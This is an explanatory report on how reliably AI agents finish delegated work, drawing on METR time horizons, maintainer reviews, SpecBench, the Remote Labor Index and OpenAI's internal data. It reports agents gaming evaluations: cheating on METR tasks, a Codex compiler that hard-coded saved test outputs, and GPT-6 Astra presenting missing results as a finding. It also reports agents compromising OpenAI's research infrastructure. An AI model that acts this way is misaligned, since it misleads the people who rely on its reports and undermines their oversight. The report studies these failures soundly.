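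The tasks behind these figures come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody gives the agent feedback along the way. A horizon therefore indicates how hard a task an agent can manage alone, not how many rounds of feedback it would need on the tasks it fails.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

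1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time.
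3. Software flags runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a method called logistic regression.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as:

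p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon, H₈₀, then determines β:

β = ln 4 / ln(H/H₈₀)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon H is 720 minutes and the 80% horizon H₈₀ is 70 minutes, so β is about 0.59. Doubling the length of a task therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because the odds fall this gradually as tasks get longer.

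The 12-hour time horizon is measured in a person's working hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go. People often mistake the time horizon for how long an agent can work alone, and even Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a detailed guide to the measure, introduces it that way.

An agent can also run all weekend on easy work without doing a task that would take a person a weekend. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR's long tasks, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault, are harder to divide.

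### Current values and how far to trust them

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2023, with the horizon doubling every 131 days on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. On the old tasks, it doubled every 165 days over the same period, so the choice of tasks noticeably affects the trend.

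*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest measurements of public models. Published in November 2026, it updates the evidence on tasks relevant to AI research and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

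One likely reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks and learns from a score, which works well when a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. Much of software development falls between the two. The shop agent's misspelled column name made a test fail at once, but only the developer knew to leave out the refunds.

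The most recent pairs of 50% and 80% horizons come from the earlier set of tasks. Metavert read these values from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
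| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

All four models date from the first months of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The intervals are wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and the set has few that are hard enough. Of its 228 tasks, 31 should take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the set are 16 hours or longer. By early 2026, the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks. METR now warns that values above 16 hours, such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, are unreliable on this set.

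In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A team choosing between two agents should ignore small differences in their time horizons. Which agent ranks higher can also depend on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% success but shorter at 80%.

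Cheating adds another uncertainty. In some runs that appeared to succeed on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). On tasks longer than eight hours, this was true of at least 16% of apparently successful runs, a figure that Metavert traces to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on February and March 2026. Before fitting the curve, METR's reviewers rescore the runs in which they find cheating, so only cheating they miss would inflate the published horizons.

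METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on how cheating was scored that METR declined to endorse any figure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours.

For unsupervised use, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense. A team that wants working software gains nothing from an agent that passes the tests without writing that software. If nobody reads the code, the team may not discover the cheating for some time.

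### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be fair to a person or an agent who has never seen the project, so the instructions and files contain everything needed. Few requests in ordinary development are that complete. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate in SWE-INTERACT fell by almost half when it received the requirements gradually. A time horizon measured with complete instructions therefore likely overstates what an agent can do with a typical opening prompt and no further messages.

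METR's time horizon may understate what an agent can do when it works with a developer who answers questions and points out faults. Thomas Kwa of METR, who helped write the original paper, asks whether a hypothetical AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets normal feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's data can't settle this, because none of its tasks involve several turns with a person.

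Kwa also cautions against assuming that a longer horizon means proportionally less work for people. Even if an agent needed half as many interventions, its remaining failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. For example, if an agent that needs ten three-minute corrections is replaced by one that needs five eight-minute corrections, the developer spends 40 minutes on corrections instead of 30.

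A time horizon doesn't include the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. Kwa says researchers would need to measure that time, using screen recordings or logs from code editors, to work out how much time an agent saves.

Human times are also hard to apply to an established project. METR compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn how the project works before changing it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. At that upper limit, a task that METR counts as 12 hours would take the project's maintainer a little over an hour. A task that a maintainer expects to take a day may therefore be far beyond a 12-hour horizon.

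Task length doesn't predict success equally well for all kinds of work. Kwa notes that horizons for visual computer use, where an agent reads a screen and clicks on things, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. This is puzzling for anyone who wants to use length to decide what to delegate, because price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and Kwa has no explanation for it.

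Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program must be able to score them, which limits how open-ended they can be. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

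The criticism of the timings matters more for the length of the horizons than for the trend. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa stands by the long-run trend and gives little weight to any one model's exact horizon. But a team deciding what to leave unsupervised needs to know the length, so Witkin's objection is serious for that purpose. The lack of tasks that punish mistakes matters too, because an agent that deletes a customer database does far more harm than one that fails a test.

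Other measurements suggest that the fitted success rates are too high for everyday work. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026. By contrast, the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, gives about 70% for a three-hour task.

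### Retrying helps with only some tasks

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

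This greatly affects how much trying again helps. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding per attempt on the tasks with mixed results, and someone can reliably tell when an attempt has worked.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved if every task has a 50% chance | Tasks solved with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

With GPT-5's pattern, more attempts can never raise the total above two-thirds. In practice, the total might rise a little higher, because METR makes only a few runs per task. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail six times in a row about half of the time, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed on every run may have been very hard for it rather than impossible.

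GPT-5 needed one attempt for a third of the tasks and might never have completed another third by retrying alone. An agent at its 50% horizon therefore can't be assumed to need two attempts on average, as the geometric model would predict.

Unlike a retry, a round of feedback can give the agent new information. GPT-5 might have solved some of the tasks it always failed if a developer had given it a one-sentence diagnosis, and might have failed others even with a detailed one. METR's runs don't show which kind of task was more common, and a team would need to know that before it could convert a time horizon into an expected number of rounds.

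The third of tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeded is the most relevant to unsupervised use, because those tasks needed neither a retry nor a reviewer. The time horizon doesn't identify them, since they take people about as long as the tasks GPT-5 always failed. A team needs its own records to learn which kinds of task its agent handles consistently.

### From 50% success to 99%

Four successes in five is not enough for a lot of unsupervised work. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to detect. METR's curve can be extended to any success rate p:

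Hₚ = H × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6 at 99%, this gives 12 hours divided by about 2,270, or 19 seconds, which is barely enough time for a person to read the request.

The estimate of the 99% horizon is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If the 80% horizon were 60 minutes instead of 70, the 99% horizon would fall to 11 seconds. Moving the 80% horizon from one end of its confidence interval to the other, with the 50% horizon fixed, changes the estimate from under a second to six minutes. The same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 99% horizon of about three minutes, roughly ten times that of Claude Opus 4.6, although Gemini's 50% horizon is only about half as long.

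The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in 2025. In his half-life model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time, so success declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes, 33 times as long as on METR's curve. The model fits jobs with many steps, where any uncorrected mistake ruins the result.

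| Human time for the task | Success on METR's fitted curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The half-life model doesn't match the rest of METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. It would put the 80% horizon at almost four hours, but the fitted curve puts it at 70 minutes, with a confidence interval that reaches only 170 minutes. The other three AI models also have shorter 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would imply.

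One reason, suggested by GPT-5's results, may be that an agent always fails some fairly short tasks but never fails some long ones. Average success would then fall more gradually with task length than if every task carried the same risk of failure per minute. A half-life might still describe one kind of task well, though not the whole mixture.

The fitted 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement either. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its predictions for short ones. Kwa points out that getting better at very hard tasks can flatten a model's curve and lower its 80% horizon. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80%. It is also a good reason not to take the 19 seconds literally, since that figure mostly reflects the curve shape METR chose, at a point far from where it has enough data to check the fit.

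METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for this reason. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's entire set of 228. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks per range. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

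The choice of curve also affects how soon high reliability might arrive. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, though it hasn't been able to measure this. If they all double every 129 days, METR's fitted rate since 2023 according to Metavert, the 80% horizon would rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to 12 hours in about 14 months. The 99% horizon would take just over two years to reach 12 hours if it started at 10 minutes, and almost four years if it started at 19 seconds.

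A team that wants to know whether its agent is 99% reliable faces the same shortage of data. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. The team would therefore need about 300 successes in a row, on the kind of work it plans to delegate and with someone checking each one carefully, before it could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

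## Would people accept the work that passes automatic tests?

People often wouldn't accept work that passes automatic tests, at least not the first version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that open-source maintainers would send back roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. Those changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models' work has also fallen short when people judged whole pieces of it, although most of it wasn't code.

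### What the maintainers rejected

Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR recruited four active maintainers, who reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library; one on Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one on pytest, which runs tests. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

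The maintainers reviewed the changes in GitHub, much as they would an ordinary pull request. Nobody told them which changes came from an AI, though they may sometimes have guessed. The projects' usual automatic checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook it when a change didn't include a test, which favored the agents.

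Maintainers also reject some human code. The researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably about finishing touches. METR adjusts for these rejections by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

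After this adjustment, approval averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged the work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. If a team gave such an agent 100 tasks and merged everything that passed, it would merge about 58 changes, and these maintainers would have objected to about 35 of them, or about 24 after adjusting for their strictness.

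Dividing by 0.68 means assuming that the maintainers reject 32% of good changes and accept no bad ones (f = 0.32 and d = 1 in the acceptance formula). If they accepted 10% of the bad changes, the share of test-passing changes that were really good would be 51%, about seven points lower.

The figures also assume that a maintainer would have rejected every change that failed the tests. In a check of 27 tasks, the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. This supports the assumption, but the sample wasn't random, and OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the benchmark's harder tasks.

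Standards varied between projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, some fixed it but broke something else, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed and still didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 won approval only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes had no problem worse than poor code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

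Some of these faults matter more than others when nobody reviews the code. A change that doesn't fix the problem has failed. A needlessly long change may run for years without trouble, but it is harder for a person or another agent to edit later.

METR also recalculated each model's 50% time horizon using the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests.

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
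|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Horizons were clearly shorter under human review, but how much shorter is uncertain. The benchmark's tasks don't differ much in length, and their human times are rough estimates such as "15 minutes to an hour," so the fitted curve extends well beyond the data. The calculation also appears to use the maintainers' raw decisions, so if they approve only 68% of human work, an agent has to come fairly close to the human rate to reach 50%.

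Dividing a current model's 12-hour horizon by six would therefore be a mistake. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 39 minutes by the tests here and two hours and 17 minutes on METR's own tasks.

An earlier comparison by METR covered one model and 18 tasks, with METR's own staff reviewing the code. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. The maintainer study had better judges and more models, but it mostly covered small repairs, so it can't show how maintainers would react to work on the day-long tasks that people now give to agents.

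### One submission and no reply

Each agent submitted one version and got no feedback from the maintainer, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. The study compared the agents' first versions with the merged versions of 47 human changes, many of which had presumably already been revised after review.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with style and project conventions, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. A team can make some of these improvements to its prompts without reviewing any code, for example by listing its conventions in the agent's standing instructions.

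A single submission is the right thing to measure for unsupervised use. The study roughly estimates how often people would accept the first submission from 2024 and 2025 agents making small repairs to well-maintained projects. It also shows that passing tests was not enough to make the agents' code acceptable. A private team with lower standards might have accepted more of it.

The study does not show how many of the rejected changes would have been acceptable after one or two rounds of feedback. Many of those with only quality problems probably would have been, since a reviewer who comments "we already have a function for this" has almost told the agent what to write. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, the reviewer may have to find the cause first, and the second version could have a new fault. Feedback helped agents a great deal in UserSWE, but few real reviewers are as persistent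 as its simulated user.

If maintainers accepted half of an agent's test-passing changes on first review, and each round of comments fixed half of those still unacceptable, 88% would be acceptable after two rounds. The study can't show whether feedback would help that much.

As a useful follow-up, METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished change, including revisions.

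### Why tests and people disagree

Tests cover only the requirements that someone thought to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines with a person guiding the work, and the compiler passed a suite of more than 900 programs that professionals use to check compilers.

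All of those programs were valid C. A compiler should also reject invalid code, such as a call that gives a function three values when it takes two, but this compiler often accepted it. It passed 83.3% of the researchers' 299 hidden tests, and nearly all of its failures were among the 61 tests that used invalid programs. The person's guidance hadn't fixed this because the test suite they relied on didn't cover invalid code.

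Maintainers know many requirements that appear in neither the tests nor the request, such as which functions other people's programs depend on. These can become tests, as in SWE-Gate, but style and maintainability are harder to test. Two versions that behave identically usually get the same score, even if one repeats the same 40 lines in three places and the maintainer has to update all three whenever those lines change. Maintainers also objected to a third of the human changes, which suggests that some of their objections are a matter of taste. Tools can detect duplication or enforce formatting, but they can't decide whether a design suits the project.

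Agents can also tailor their code to the tests they can see. Zhao and colleagues measured this by having agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a parser for a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each agent got a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. In the shop's case, visible tests might check discounts and the export separately, while a hidden test would export a discounted order.

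The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most systems, but their scores on the hidden tests were much lower. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts.

The most blatant case was a C compiler written by OpenAI's Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When its compiler recognized a test program, it looked up the saved output and produced code that printed it. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

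Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the lookup table instead because it selected versions by their visible score. A person who saw only the scores would have made the same choice, but one who opened the file would have seen the problem almost immediately.

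Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group results, but it couldn't group by a column from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score at the expense of the real goal. That term seems too broad, because the database may have been the best the agent could manage, especially with a limit of ten minutes per step (20 for compilers).

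The researchers' experiment with extra tests supports this reading. When they let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for a database task shrank from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other systems it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but had no sign that it was needed.

More self-correction did not reliably close the gap either, and agents that kept revising against the visible tests sometimes ended up with a larger gap than they had earlier in the run. The gap also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size alone was a weak predictor.

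So a team that relies on tests should hide some of them from the agent, and the hidden tests should combine features the way customers do. Even then, a high score is evidence only about the behavior the tests cover.

### How newer models do when people judge the result

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

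Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar test in October of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored each result on the points it would check in an employee's work, and only a score of 100% would make a task safe to automate.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those points on average. This is not the share of tasks they finished. Epoch would have rejected or asked for changes to every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

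Some of the errors would have been hard to catch automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. An automatic check that the report was complete and included results would probably have passed this report.

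The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks such as planning research or designing a graphic in Epoch's style, so poor results on the whole set are only weak evidence about software. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch's staff now partly automate it.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole projects from freelancers on Upwork, half of which took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

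Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks Claude Fable 5 first, with 15.8% of projects accepted, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the big improvement to July 2026 and puts the figure at 16.1%, which was an early result from 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so 15.8% may be too low for the best current model.

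Most of these projects aren't software either. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 23 kinds of work, including software and game development, architecture, design and video animation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) classes it as a test of non-coding work. An agent could fail every animation and 3D modeling project and still write a good web application.

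When the benchmark launched, 46% of failed projects had work of amateur quality and 36% were incomplete, with some counted under both. A simple program can detect a missing file, but it generally takes a person to judge whether a logo or a floor plan looks professional.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate matched the human one for older models. But among newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a judge like this could help a team choose between agents, but not decide whether an agent's work is good enough to use.

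One architecture project shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. A reviewer has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture to notice this.

The agents in the July results had already revised their work several times. A second AI played a demanding client, inspecting each result and sending it back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the work, but even the best agent's results were unacceptable on five out of six projects. As in the maintainer study, no agent received comments from the people who made the final decision.

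The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took professionals longer, whereas the time-horizon method assumes that success falls as projects get longer. Transcribing music is still too hard for current models, though a skilled person can do it quickly. Models can also finish some coding and digital art work in minutes that would take a person hours.

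## How much delegated work do agents finish without help inside AI companies?

At OpenAI, coding agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. The rest failed or needed a person to intervene at least once. Researchers gave the agents these tasks because they wanted the work done, so the figures are closer to everyday use than METR's. They are also harder to trust, because nobody wrote tests for the tasks or timed a person doing them.

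Google has published a similar measurement. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that both companies' data show agents are reliable only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes, 30 to 40 times shorter than benchmarks suggest.

### How OpenAI estimates success

For its first report, published in September 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent review its researchers' coding sessions and classify each task's outcome. The company grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would have taken, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who maintain infrastructure or manage projects.

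OpenAI updated the method in November and extended the results to October:

| Estimated human time | Finished alone in March | Finished alone in October | Failed or needed help in March | Failed or needed help in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 77% | 54% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 87% | 65% |

The last two columns group agents that needed one sentence of advice with agents that produced nothing usable. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone was less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of tasks eventually succeeded. The real total is probably lower, since better agents should need help with a smaller share of their successes.

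This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern," able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate a lot. If a quarter of all tasks had no clear result, a reported success rate of 46% could mean that agents finished anywhere from 35% to 60% of all tasks alone.

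Better agents may not explain all of the rise since March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Between January and August, they used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, both of which agents do well. If agents finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of other tasks without help, and monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the work, the overall rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the rate down.

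Researchers also had less attention to give each agent. From May to October, the time agents worked each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, and by October two-thirds of researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once. Someone watching four agents will miss chances to step in that they would take if they were watching one. The classifier should count the work as a failure if it then fails visibly, but may count it as a success without help if it contains a mistake that nobody notices.

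A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

### Which work agents finish alone

Success varied more by kind of work than by task length. OpenAI's report gives figures for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users). The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more kinds of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October results for three broader areas, which may overlap with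 the narrower tasks.

| Kind of work | Finished alone | Failed or needed help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 21% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 28% |
| Communication (broad area) | 69% | 31% |
| Analysis (broad area) | 58% | 42% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad area) | 43% | 57% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 65% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 71% |
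| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 75% |

Agents do best on tasks that mostly involve reading and reporting. An agent monitoring a training run compares the run's readings with expected values and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Someone who asks a technical question can usually try the answer immediately. Researchers' behavior supports the high figure for questions. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels have declined, and attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026. One team stopped its sessions to focus on other system improvements.

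Inference code has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct, so it can be unacceptable in more ways. An environment for training or evaluation consists of tasks and a way to score them. If a model can get a high score without doing the task, the environment still runs without an error, so someone has to think of the loophole to find it.

The low figure for launching training runs, 35%, is more surprising, because starting a job sounds routine. Researchers may check the settings and step in early because a bad launch wastes a lot of expensive computing time. In that case, the figure partly reflects the cost of a mistake, and the same agent might finish more launches alone if the runs were cheap.

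The 79% for monitoring may be too high for a different reason. An agent that misses a slowly developing fault stays silent, just as it would if there were no fault. Even if the figure is accurate, about one monitoring task in five failed or needed a person, which is a lot if nobody else is watching the run.

Agents do much worse when success is hard to define. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both of the agents' attempts, but they knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

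The agents had asked AI reviewers for criticism as they worked, and those reviewers had raised many of the same problems as the authors later did. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying a different approach, so an automatic reviewer won't be enough for work like this if the agent can't act on the criticism.

OpenAI's own researchers have made similar complaints, telling the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before building on it at a larger scale. According to TechRadar, agents also struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction. This is a reason to think the 46% is too high, because a classifier, like a researcher, could count work as finished before its mistakes are found.

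An agent that finishes less than half of its longer tasks alone can still be very useful to a researcher, provided someone is there to help with the rest. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a 2024 model.

### Google's nine minutes and Naam's comparison

When Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model, it published a chart of success by task length. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads the chart as showing that success reaches 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

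Google still checks its agents' most important code. Argon agents are helping to translate old programs, including more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core, into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Google audits these rewrites automatically and by hand before using them, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*.

Naam puts the 80% point for OpenAI at 16 minutes. Naam raised this from the lower figure implied by OpenAI's own data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

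The two October figures in OpenAI's report lead to a similar answer. If we treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two groups, METR's curve through those figures crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, since this calculation includes none of Naam's adjustments and extends the curve to much shorter tasks.

Naam compares these numbers with time horizons, which METR bases on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam estimates the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score of AI ability. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. The horizons estimated this way are 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six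 hours, respectively.

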